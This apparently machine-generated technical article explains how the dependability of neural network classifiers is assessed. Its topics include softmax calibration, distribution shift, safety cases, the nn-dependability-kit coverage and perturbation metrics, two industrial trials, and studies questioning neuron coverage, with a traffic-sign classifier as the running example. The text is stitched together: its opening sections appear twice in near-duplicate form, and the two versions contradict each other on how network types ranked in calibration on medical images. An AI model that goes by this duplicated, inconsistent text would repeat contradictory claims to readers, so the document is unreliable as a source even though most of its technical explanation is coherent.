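# Software tools for assessing the dependability of neural network classifiers and the confidence of their classifications

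## What has to be shown about a classifier, and why its own score is not enough

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, using numerical parameters fitted to labelled examples during training. Such programs read traffic signs in cars, look for disease in medical images and grade sleep recordings. When a wrong answer could injure someone, the system around the classifier needs certification. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) uses the term to mean a third party's written assurance that a product conforms to specified requirements. That third party needs evidence, and researchers have written a good deal of open-source software to produce it.

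A traffic-sign classifier for a car is a good running example because the data are public. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) contains more than 50,000 photographs of German road signs in 43 classes. People label 98.84% of its test images correctly, and the best networks exceed 99.4%. A carmaker can therefore have a network that beats people on the standard test, but an assessor would want much more evidence than that score before the network goes into a car.

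### Dependability

Dependability is the general term for what an assessor looks for in a classifier. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines it as the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. The paper's criterion for deciding whether a system is dependable is that the system avoids failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable.

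Dependability has five attributes in their scheme. Reliability is continuity of correct service, which for the sign classifier means reading one sign after another correctly over a long drive. Availability is readiness for correct service, so the classifier has to answer while the car can still act. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences. A classifier that keeps confusing two parking signs is unreliable but probably safe, whereas a single misread stop sign may kill someone. Integrity is the absence of improper alterations, for example to the stored parameters. Maintainability is the ability to undergo repairs and modifications, such as retraining when a country introduces a new sign.

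Test accuracy measures reliability, and only for images that resemble the test images. It also gives every mistake equal weight, so it carries very little information about safety.

### From image to score

A classifier also gives a score with each answer. The score looks like what an assessor wants, so it helps to know how the classifier calculates it.

A network is a chain of layers. As Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, set it out, each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds constants, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Their worked example has two inputs, two hidden layers and two output classes:

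- z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂) and z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)
- y₁ = z₃ and y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, z₁ and z₂ are both 1, z₃ is 4, z₄ is 1, and the outputs are y₁ = 4 and y₂ = −9. These raw outputs, one per class, are called logits. The network predicts the class with the largest logit.

Softmax is the function that turns logits into scores. For the 43 classes of GTSRB:

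score of class k = exp(yₖ) / (exp(y₁) + exp(y₂) + … + exp(y₄₃))

The scores look like probabilities because the exponential makes each one positive and the division makes them add up to 1. In the toy network above, softmax gives class 1 a score of 0.999998, even though nobody trained the network. Its weights are small whole numbers that suit a textbook example, and the score isn't based on any labelled images or any count of right and wrong answers.

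The toy network's score also depends on the size of the input. Shrinking the input to (0.1, 0) lowers the score of class 1 to about 0.79, while enlarging it to (10, 0) gives a score that differs from 1 only beyond the fiftieth decimal place. Multiplying the input by ten multiplies the gap between the logits by ten, and softmax turns a large gap into near-certainty. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that ReLU networks in general almost always give high scores far from their training data, where low scores would be preferable. Pixel values have a maximum, so a photograph cannot be scaled up indefinitely as a pair of numbers can, and the paper offers a training method that reduces the effect for images. But a standard network has no built-in tendency to lower its score on unfamiliar inputs.

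### Why 0.99 is not a 99% chance

Scores would still be useful if they were calibrated, meaning that they matched how often the classifier is right. Of the signs that receive a score of 0.9, for example, a calibrated classifier labels 90% correctly. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) explains why this matters in practice. A car should rely more on its other sensors when its network is likely to be wrong about an obstacle, which it can do only if the score drops in those cases.

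The expected calibration error measures the mismatch between a classifier's scores and its accuracy. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the fraction of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. In "On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks", a 110-layer network had an error of 16.53% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and its scores were too high.

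The way networks are trained largely explains this. Training usually minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the score given to the correct class. A correct answer with a score of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105, and the same answer with a score of 0.99 has a loss of 0.010. Once the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, the easiest way to lower the loss further is to raise the scores, whether or not the network will do equally well on new images. Guo and colleagues found that late in one training run the test error fell from 29% to 27%, while the scores fitted the test data less and less well and became worse estimates of probability.

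Much of this miscalibration is easy to correct, at least on data similar to the training data. Guo and colleagues use temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number chosen on labelled images not used in training. This cut that network's calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26% without changing any of its answers.

A classifier's scores can be too low as well as too high, so discounting them is not a reliable correction. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer image models tend to give scores that are too low on familiar data. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of ImageNet images correctly, with a calibration error of 0.094. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but much better calibrated, with an error of 0.038. The ranking of network types was different on four sets of medical images. A score of 0.99 can therefore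 correspond to an actual accuracy above or below 99%, and the only way to find out which is to check the scores against labelled data from the intended application.

### Distribution shift

Checking a classifier against labelled data relies on an assumption, stated by Guo and colleagues, that the data for training, adjustment and testing all come from the same distribution. This assumption fails on the road, where the classifier receives data that differ from the data engineers used to train and test it. This difference is called distribution shift, and snow, a new camera or a different country's signs can cause it.

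*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) measured how bad this gets for traffic signs, using CURE-TSR, a collection with 14 classes of sign and five grades of simulated bad weather. A network trained only on clean images did well on clean images, but its accuracy dropped below 70% in the heaviest snow and to 57.9% in the heaviest rain. The calibration error exceeded 30% in both cases, so the network's scores were far from its actual accuracy.

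Adding artificially distorted copies of the images to the training data, a popular remedy, did even worse, with 29.7% accuracy in the heaviest rain. Training on imitation snow from a learned generator raised accuracy in the worst snow to about 76%, but the calibration error stayed around 20%. These were small networks on images of 32 by 32 pixels. A production system would presumably lose less accuracy, though I would still expect it to lose some.

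## What has to be shown about a classifier, and why its own score is not enough

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, using numerical parameters fitted to labelled examples during training. Such programs read traffic signs in cars, look for disease in medical images and grade sleep recordings. When a wrong answer could injure someone, the system containing the classifier needs certification. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) uses "certification" to mean a third party's written assurance that a product conforms to specified requirements. The third party needs evidence to give that assurance, and researchers have written much open-source software to produce it.

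A traffic-sign classifier for a car is a good running example because the data are public. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) contains more than 50,000 photographs of road signs in 43 classes. People label 98.84% of its test images correctly, and the best networks label more than 99.4% correctly. An assessor would want much more evidence than that percentage before such a network was used in a car.

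### Dependability

Dependability is the general term for what the assessor is trying to establish. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines it as the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. Its criterion for deciding whether a system is dependable is that the system avoids failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable.

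Dependability has five main attributes in their scheme. Reliability is continuity of correct service, which for the sign classifier means reading one sign after another correctly over a long drive. Availability is readiness for correct service, so the classifier has to answer while the car can still act on it. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences. A classifier that keeps confusing two parking signs is unreliable but probably safe, whereas a single misread stop sign may kill someone. Integrity is the absence of improper alterations, for example to the stored parameters. Maintainability is the ability to be repaired and modified, for example by retraining when a country introduces a new sign.

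Test accuracy measures reliability, but only for images that resemble the test images. It also counts every mistake equally, so it provides very little information about safety.

### From image to score

A classifier also gives a score with each answer. How this score is calculated matters because it appears to be what an assessor wants.

A network is a chain of layers. As Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, set it out, each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds constants, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Their worked example has two inputs, two hidden layers and two output classes:

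- z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂) and z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)
- y₁ = z₃ and y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, then z₁ and z₂ are both 1, z₃ is 4, z₄ is 1, and the outputs are y₁ = 4 and y₂ = −9. These raw outputs, one per class, are called logits. The class with the largest logit is the network's answer.

Softmax is the function that turns logits into scores. For the 43 classes of GTSRB:

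score of class k = exp(yₖ) / (exp(y₁) + exp(y₂) + … + exp(y₄₃))

Softmax scores look like probabilities because the exponential makes each one positive and the division makes them add up to 1. In the toy network, softmax gives class 1 a score of 0.999998, even though nobody trained the network. Its weights are small whole numbers that suit a textbook example, and the score isn't based on any labelled images or any count of right and wrong answers.

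The size of the input also affects the score. At (0.1, 0) the score of class 1 is about 0.79, and at (10, 0) it differs from 1 only beyond the fiftieth decimal place. Multiplying this input by ten multiplies the gap between the logits by ten, and softmax turns a large gap into a score close to 1. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that ReLU networks almost always give high scores far from their training data, where low scores would be appropriate. Pixel values have a maximum, so a photograph cannot be scaled up without limit as a pair of numbers can. For images, the paper offers a training method that reduces the effect, a protection that ordinary training lacks.

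### Why 0.99 is not a 99% chance

Scores would still be useful if they were calibrated, meaning that they matched how often the classifier is right. Of the signs that receive a score of 0.9, for example, it would classify 90% correctly. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the practical reason this matters. A car whose network is unsure about an obstacle should rely more on its other sensors, and it can only do so if the score drops when the network is likely to be wrong.

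The expected calibration error measures the mismatch between a classifier's scores and its accuracy. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by score and finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the fraction of correct answers. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the error was 16.53%, and the scores were mostly too high.

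Part of the explanation is how networks are trained. Training usually minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the score that the correct class receives. A correct answer with a score of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105, and the same answer with a score of 0.99 has a loss of 0.010. Once the network gets nearly all its training images right, raising the scores still lowers the loss, whether or not the network will do equally well on new images. Guo and colleagues observed this late in one training run, when the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the scores became steadily worse as probability estimates for the test data.

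Temperature scaling easily corrects much of this, at least on data similar to the training data. It divides all logits by one number, chosen using labelled images held out from training. This cut the calibration error of the 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%, and it cannot change which class scores highest.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer image models tend to give scores that are too low on familiar data. A cautious engineer therefore cannot correct for miscalibration simply by discounting every score. One of the newer models, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of its ImageNet test images correctly, with a calibration error of 0.094. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but much better calibrated, at 0.038. On four sets of medical images, the age of the design made no difference, and convolutional networks were consistently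 better calibrated. A score of 0.99 can therefore correspond to a chance of being correct that is above or below 99%, and an engineer can find out which by checking the scores against labelled data from the application.

### Distribution shift

Checking against labelled data relies on an assumption, stated by Guo and colleagues, that the data for training, adjustment and testing all come from the same distribution. This assumption often fails on the road. Distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used to train and test a classifier and the data it receives in use. Snow, a new camera or a different country's signs can cause it.

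*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a traffic sign classifier on CURE-TSR, a dataset with 14 classes of sign and five grades of bad weather. The network was trained only on clean images and did well on them, but its accuracy dropped below 70% in the heaviest snow and to 57.9% in the heaviest rain. Its calibration error exceeded 30% in both cases.

Adding artificially distorted copies of the images to the training data, a popular remedy, did even worse, with 29.7% accuracy in the heaviest rain. Training on images from a generator that had learned to imitate snow raised accuracy in the worst snow to about 76%, but the calibration error stayed around 20%. These were small networks classifying images of 32 by 32 pixels. A production system might well lose less accuracy, but it would probably still lose some.

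Adjusting the scores beforehand doesn't solve this. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) shows that, after temperature scaling, calibration error rises under distribution shift for every model it compares. Hekler and colleagues found that for one network, EVA, every adjustment method left the scores further from the truth than no adjustment would have under the two heaviest grades of image corruption. A likely reason is that the adjustment raises scores that are too low on clean images, and corruption then lowers accuracy below the raised scores.

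GTSRB alone is not enough to determine how the example classifier behaves in bad weather, because its images carry no record of the weather. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) had to add nine kinds of degradation, including rain, darkness and a dirty lens. The same study also shows that the data are limited in variety. The 39,209 training images come from only 1,307 series, each showing one physical sign as a car approaches it. That is about 30 pictures per sign, which is much weaker evidence than pictures of 30 different signs.

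### Failure without a bug

A self-driving car can misread a sign in snow even when its code runs exactly as written and its processor works perfectly. *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) says that dangerous behaviour in automated driving can be caused solely by the process of building a system from data, for instance when a network does something unexpected between training examples that it classifies correctly.

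In the older vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, a service can fail because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Engineers write down the rules for conventional software, but a learned classifier's rules come from the training data, as Tambon and colleagues put it, so the specification has to include the data and the learning process as well. If the training photographs contain no snow, that omission is a gap in the specification that code review will not find.

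In the 1990s, Nabney, Paven and colleagues, in *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, compared the training software to a compiler and the trained parameters to machine code. An assessor can examine the training software by ordinary methods. The parameters are the part specific to the application, and people can't read them as they read source code. They concluded that assessing a network is necessarily statistical, and thought this might be an advantage, since safety arguments usually set limits on the probability of failure anyway.

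### Three meanings of confidence

The word "confidence" causes a lot of confusion in statistical assessment because it has three meanings. A machine-learning engineer who reports a confidence of 0.99 for a stop sign usually means the softmax score of one prediction. A statistician's 95% confidence level means that the procedure used to compute a bound yields one that holds in at least 95% of repetitions with fresh samples. An assessor's confidence is a judgement of how strongly the evidence supports the claim that the system is fit for use.

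In *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models*, Oberman, Finlay and colleagues (2019) sorted photographs from CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset related to CIFAR-100, into bins by how much a network's outputs varied when they randomly switched parts of it off. The network correctly classified 99.83% of the 2,500 images in the bins with the least variation. From this count they derived, with 99.5% confidence, a lower bound of about 96.4% on the true accuracy for such images.

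The 99.83% is an empirical confidence, estimated by counting correct answers among similar cases. The 99.5% describes the reliability of the bound. Neither figure is a softmax score, and an assessor could not tell from either whether the images from a car's camera in November resemble those 2,500. No formula answers that question, though evidence can help answer it.

### From assessors' guidelines to open toolkits

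Nabney and colleagues tried to give assessors a method, in a joint project between Aston University and Lloyd's Register, a commercial assessor of safety and quality. Under their guidelines, assessors check both that the developers worked in a controlled way and that the finished network passes its tests and meets its specification. Neither check is sufficient alone. The team then applied the guidelines to two real projects.

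One was Questar, a system that graded sleep second by second from brain recordings. It graded a night's recording in 10 seconds, a task that took an expert about an hour. Its testing was thorough, with 7,200 samples, but the developers had set performance targets only at the end of the project, and nobody had asked clinicians how serious each kind of mistake would be. The error bars, which were meant to indicate how far to trust each output, "proved not to be robust". Questar tended to classify unfamiliar data as wakefulness, and the running system had no means of detecting such data. The other project, an engine controller, relied on an untested assumption about noise in the measurements.

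Nabney and colleagues concluded that a well-developed network could undergo checks about as effective as those for conventional software. Their list of gaps has held up better than this conclusion, which is a strong one to draw from only two applications. One was an early-stage project from Aston itself, and neither used anything like today's deep image classifiers.

Such findings go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which uses boxes for goals, strategies for dividing goals into smaller ones, assumptions, and items of evidence. Cheng and colleagues drew one for a driving network. They divided its top goal, that the network functions correctly, by phase, from data preparation through training and testing to operation. The testing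 phase includes a smaller goal, that the network copes with known disturbances such as haze, supported by a measurement of how much its scores fall. The diagram also includes the assumption that the hardware and software contain no faults, which needs separate justification. Cheng and colleagues call the diagram simplified and possibly incomplete.

That diagram accompanied nn-dependability-kit, one of several open toolkits that appeared between 2018 and 2020. Others took on narrower jobs: confident-nn estimates confidence by counting on labelled data, and SafeML compares data from operation with training data. For the sign classifier, the evidence that tools of this sort can supply comes in these kinds:

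| Kind of evidence | Question about the sign classifier |
|---|---|
| Test coverage and perturbation tests | Do the test images cover night, rain and dirty lenses in combination, and how far do scores fall when an image gets worse? |
| Confidence checked on labelled data | Of the signs with a score near 0.99, how many did the classifier get right? |
| Statistical guarantees for single predictions | Which short list of classes will include the right one in, say, 95% of cases? |
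| Estimated failure rate | How often will the classifier misread a sign on the roads where the car will drive? |
| Formal proof | Can any change of the pixels within a stated limit turn this stop sign into something else? |
| Injected hardware faults | What happens to the answer if a bit in memory flips? |
| Runtime monitoring of one input | Is this image close enough to the training data for the car to act on the answer? |
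| Comparison of operating and training data | Have the images of the past hour drifted away from those used in training? |

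## Test coverage and perturbation metrics

nn-dependability-kit calculates how well a set of images covers the conditions in which a classifier will work, and how the classifier reacts when someone degrades those images or covers part of them. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, proposed most of its metrics. They wanted to measure four attributes of a network. Robustness is resistance to distortion and deliberate manipulation. Interpretability is how well people can understand what the network has learned. Completeness means that the training data cover the important scenarios, and correctness means that the network does its task without errors.

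| Metric | Attributes it is meant to measure |
|---|---|
| Scenario k-projection coverage | Completeness, correctness |
| Neuron k-projection coverage | Completeness, correctness |
| Spread of neuron activation counts | Robustness, completeness, interpretability |
| Perturbation loss | Robustness, correctness |
| Interpretation precision | Interpretability, correctness |
| Occlusion sensitivity | Robustness, interpretability |
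| Severity-weighted confusion | Correctness |

The right-hand column gives only the inventors' intentions. Their paper illustrates the metrics with small examples but does not test experimentally whether networks that score better on them make fewer mistakes in use.

### Coverage of driving conditions

A team that collects test images by driving as far as possible may end up with thousands of nearly identical scenes. Scenario coverage is a more systematic approach. Engineers list the operating conditions that matter, give each a few possible values, and count how many combinations of values their images include. For the A9 motorway near Munich, Cheng and colleagues used five conditions:

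- weather: cloudy, rainy or sunny
- time: day or night
- lane: inner or outer
- curvature: straight, bending left or bending right
- road surface: dry or wet

These conditions have 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations. Six photographs, each showing a different combination, cover 6/72 of them, or 8.3%. Complete coverage soon becomes impossible as the number of conditions grows. Forty conditions with only two values each have 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion.

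Scenario k-projection coverage counts smaller groups of conditions. For every choice of k conditions, one lists all the combinations of their values. Each is a cell, and an image fills the cells that match its conditions:

scenario k-projection coverage = filled cells / all cells

With k = 2 the cells are pairs, such as rain at night or a wet road in the outer lane. The A9 example has 57 pairs: nine for weather with curvature, six for weather with time, and so on. Each image fills ten of them, one for each way of choosing two conditions out of five. The six images together fill 32, so the coverage is 32/57, or 56%.

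The kit can also propose the next image to collect. It represents each value of each condition by a 0-1 variable, and a solver searches for the combination that fills the most empty cells. For the A9 photographs, the solver proposed a cloudy night, the inner lane, a right-hand bend and a dry road. That image would fill seven more pairs and raise the coverage to 39/57, or 68%. Engineers can exclude impossible scenes by adding rules such as "sunny + night ≤ 1", which stops the solver from proposing sunshine at night.

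Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, supplied the theory. The number of images needed to cover all combinations grows exponentially with the number of conditions, but for a fixed k the number needed for full k-projection coverage grows only polynomially. In their example, 20 conditions with three values each have about 3.5 billion combinations and only 1,710 pairs. (They also give 10,260 triples, which seems to be a slip, since their formula gives 30,780.)

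They also let engineers attach weights to the values. A cell then needs as many images as the product of the weights of its values. If night has weight 3 and rain has weight 2, full coverage requires six images of rainy nights, and a seventh does not increase coverage.

Full coverage of pairs is easier to reach than it sounds. Suppose the list for the sign classifier has three conditions: day or night, dry or rainy, and a clean or dirty lens. Four images fill all 12 pairs:

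- a dry day with a clean lens
- a rainy day with a dirty lens
- a dry night with a dirty lens
- a rainy night with a clean lens

None of the images shows a rainy night through a dirty lens. Setting k = 3 would reveal this gap but require more images.

The result also depends on which conditions are listed. The A9 list has no entry for snow, so a set of images could reach 100% coverage without any images of snow. Somebody has to label every image with its conditions, which for GTSRB would include adding the missing weather labels.

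### Coverage of neurons

Engineers can count combinations inside the network in the same way. A ReLU neuron is on when its output is positive and off when its output is zero. In layers close to the output, Cheng and colleagues treat an active neuron as a sign that the network has detected some feature of the image. For a layer with c neurons:

neuron k-projection coverage = filled cells / (C(c, k) · 2ᵏ)

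C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of c, and 2ᵏ is the number of possible on-off patterns of k neurons. A layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ complete patterns, but with k = 2 it has only C(256, 2) × 2² = 130,560 cells. Cheng and colleagues' published software includes a worked example that generates new test cases for a traffic-sign network to fill more of these cells.

With k = 2, the first image gives 25% coverage, because it puts each pair of neurons into one of its four states. A value just above 25% therefore means hardly any neuron changed state between images.

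The kit's third metric describes how much the number of active neurons varies among images of the same scenario, such as stop signs in rain. One divides the possible counts into γ equal ranges and sorts the images into groups G₁ to G_γ accordingly. If G_j is the largest group, then:

spread = images outside G_{j−1}, G_j and G_{j+1} / all images

Suppose a layer has 80 neurons, γ is 4, and the groups contain 5, 70, 20 and 5 images. The second group is the largest and the first and third are its neighbours, so only the five images in the fourth group count, and the spread is 5%. Cheng and colleagues reason that images of the same scenario should activate similar numbers of neurons, so a large spread should be explained. But the metric does not depend on which neurons are active. Two images that each activate 30 neurons count as alike even if they have no active neuron in common.

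### Perturbed and partly covered images

Perturbation loss measures how much the score falls when an image gets worse. An engineer chooses some transformations T₁ to Tₙ, such as rotation or added noise, and a strength ε. For each image x, one finds the transformation that lowers the score most, and then averages over the test set:

perturbation loss = average over x of minᵢ [score(Tᵢ(x, ε)) − score(x)]

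One of the transformations is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which slightly shifts every pixel in the direction that most increases the network's error. FGSM reduced the score for one photograph of a car from 0.91 to 0.69, more than two other perturbations did. That photograph contributes −0.22 to the average.

The kit can also report the average and largest drop for each transformation separately. Cheng and colleagues applied seven perturbations to a GTSRB image of the sign that ends a no-overtaking zone. The network gave the original image a score of 100%. Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel, cut the score to 16.6% and changed the predicted class. From results on the full data set, Cheng and colleagues concluded that the network performed well under haze and fog but needed improvement against FGSM and snow.

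An engineer can use such a result to decide which images to add to the training data, but it is weaker evidence about accuracy, because a sign whose score falls from 100% to 60% still gets the same class. Temperature scaling would change the perturbation losses without changing any predicted class. The comparison between fog and snow also depends on how thick the simulated fog is and how heavy the simulated snow is.

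Two further metrics use partly covered images to find out what the network's answer depends on. One covers a small patch of the image, records the score of the original class, moves the patch and repeats. The positions where the score falls below a chosen threshold form the set H. A person also has to outline the object, and the positions where the patch covers some of it form the set O. Then:

interpretation precision = |H ∩ O| / |H|

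occlusion sensitivity = |H ∩ O| / |O|

In the example from Cheng and colleagues, a pedestrian occupies 30 positions. The score drops at nine positions, five of them on the pedestrian, so the interpretation precision is 5/9 and the occlusion sensitivity is 5/30.

Low precision suggests that the network relies on an object's surroundings. In one street scene, the network detected a red car mainly from the car itself, but its score for a person standing in front of the car depended heavily on other parts of the picture. The suggested remedy is to add images of the same kind of object in different surroundings. High occlusion sensitivity means that a small obstruction, such as a sticker on a sign, could cause an error in any of many places.

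### Weighting mistakes by severity

Severity-weighted confusion gives dangerous mistakes more weight than harmless ones. In its simplest form, one multiplies the number n of mistakes of each kind by a weight w, adds the products and divides by the number of images N:

weighted confusion = Σ w(A→B) · n(A→B) / N

Cheng and colleagues rank the weights but don't give them numbers. They give the highest weight to mistaking a pedestrian for background, followed by mistaking a vehicle for background and then a pedestrian for a vehicle. All other mistakes share the lowest weight. The developer and assessor would have to agree on numbers, preferably before they see the results, because the choice can change which of two networks scores better.

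### Two industrial trials

The Munich research institute fortiss, which develops the kit, reports in *Open source toolbox to support safety engineering of neural networks* that engineers have applied it to autonomous driving, medical images and space navigation. Cheng and colleagues also report that a proprietary version helped to improve a motorway driving component at Audi, but they give no figures.

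Two trials from 2019 and 2020 are much better documented. In *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments*, Sahu, Vállez and colleagues (2020) conclude that the kit increased accuracy, made the networks more robust and helped developers to trust them. They worked at fortiss, which developed the kit, and at Ubotica and ISSD, the two companies that used it. No comparable team built the same network without the kit, so the trials show how engineers used the metrics but can't show how much the metrics improved the outcome.

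Ubotica trained a classifier to detect diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, using 9,316 retinal images with signs of the disease and 25,810 without. During training, the team measured neuron coverage with k = 2 in a layer of 512 neurons. For images of diseased eyes, coverage rose from 36% after the first pass through the data to 64% after the twentieth, then fell to 34% by the 110th. The team attributed the rise to the network learning features of the retina, and the fall to it losing features left over from earlier training on everyday photographs.

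The engineers concluded from the low coverage that the network could work with fewer neurons. Low coverage is normally taken as a sign that the test images are too few or too similar. The coverage figure alone is compatible with both explanations.

The team then pruned the network by 74%, removing 2% of its channels at a time and retraining in between. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 77.0% to 76.9%, and prediction took less than half as long. But accuracy on diseased eyes fell from 63.0% to 59.1%. Some of this drop may be due to chance, since a version pruned by 38% reached 64.0%. In a screening programme, though, missing a disease is usually a more serious error than a false alarm. Severity-weighted confusion, which the team did not use, would have made the drop more visible.

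Perturbation loss produced the most informative result of the trial. Gaussian noise reduced the average score by about 50% for diseased eyes but only 10% for healthy ones. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, reduced it by about 80% for healthy eyes but only 5% for diseased ones. The developers suspected that Gaussian noise hides the small lesions the classifier uses to detect the disease, while black and white specks resemble lesions. This explanation fits both results, but they did not test it separately. An average over all images would have hidden the difference between classes, so it makes sense to calculate perturbation loss for each class.

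The kit's activation monitor also flagged 27 test images that produced neuron patterns absent from training. The classifier got only 18 of them right, although their average scores were between 92% and 98%, depending on the true and predicted class. The sample is small, but it is an example of high scores on unfamiliar images. These images accounted for only nine of the classifier's 784 errors on the 3,483 test images.

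ISSD, a company in Ankara, wanted to detect pedestrians and stationary vehicles in images from road tunnel cameras. It used YOLOv3, a standard object detection network. In a layer that the team reduced to 255 values, neuron coverage with k = 2 was 25.39% for 40 images and 25.58% for 509 images, barely above the minimum of 25%. The published counts imply that only two of the 255 neurons changed state across the 40 images, and only three across the 509.

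The team again concluded that pruning would be a good next step. The images may have contributed to this conclusion, since a tunnel looks much the same all day. Sahu and colleagues give this constancy as their reason for not calculating scenario coverage.

The standard network lost an average of 95% of its score under each of six kinds of artificial noise. The team retrained it with noisy images, which produced one model that coped better with snow and haze and another that coped better with noise from the camera hardware. They chose the second because bad weather affects only the cameras near the tunnel entrances. According to the published losses, even the best model for hardware noise still lost 92% to 92.7% of its score under that noise. Keeping 8% of the score instead of 5% is an improvement, but the detector will probably still miss pedestrians.

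In a 32-minute test recording of ordinary video, the finished system found all 97 stationary vehicles and all 186 pedestrians, with 27 false alarms. The company's older system, which did not use a neural network, missed 25 of these events and raised 57 false alarms. This is good evidence for replacing the old system but not evidence that the kit helped, because YOLOv3 might have performed just as well without it.

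### Does higher neuron coverage find more faults?

Neuron coverage is older than the kit. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced it as a counterpart to code coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests execute. Code coverage says little about a network, whose learned behaviour lies in its parameters. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test image:

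neuron coverage = neurons with output above t for some test image / all neurons

The paper presents the percentage of neurons covered as a measure of how thoroughly a network was tested. The 10,000 test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

Among the many later variants, k-multisection coverage divides the range of each neuron's outputs in training into k sections and counts the sections that the tests reach, while boundary coverage counts outputs outside that range. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides DNNCov, a tool that measures six such criteria. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes DeepCT, which counts combinations of neurons within a layer and so closely resembles the kit's neuron k-projection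 coverage.

The kit's developers had doubts about this approach. Cheng and colleagues argued in their paper on projection coverage that criteria based on a network's internal structure were less likely to bring direct benefits than criteria based on driving conditions, because engineers cannot decide in advance what an individual neuron will represent. The same three researchers then helped to propose neuron k-projection coverage, which is based on internal structure.

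The early evidence in favour of neuron coverage came largely from adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Researchers added these to a test set, saw the coverage rise, and inferred that higher coverage meant a better test. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, pointed out that this also makes the test set larger. With 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, k-multisection coverage was 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 ordinary images instead raised it to 64.50%.

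They repeated the comparison with test sets of equal size. For nine pairs of data set and network, they built hundreds of sets that mixed ordinary and adversarial images in random proportions. Coverage on the five neuron-based criteria generally did not rise with the share of images that the network got wrong.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) deliberately increased coverage by modifying two methods of generating adversarial examples so that the altered images would also activate inactive neurons. They generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and successful attacks, and 33 showed a negative one. In 44 results, higher coverage was associated with less natural images. They warn against making neuron coverage the goal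 when generating tests, because a test generator can raise it with unrealistic images, but they don't call the metric useless.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that the early successes of coverage-guided testing came from the search for adversarial examples rather than from coverage itself. Its preliminary experiments found adversarial examples almost everywhere in the finely divided space that the coverage criteria define, whereas natural images were sparse. A program that looks for adversarial examples will therefore find faults whether or not it also tries to raise coverage.

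Coverage can also guide the generation of images for retraining. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared coverage-based retraining with existing adversarial training. They found that coverage-driven methods of generating test images are less effective than gradient-based ones, which, like FGSM, use the network's error to decide how to change each pixel. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replicated that work, added a larger network and higher-resolution images, and confirmed the finding.

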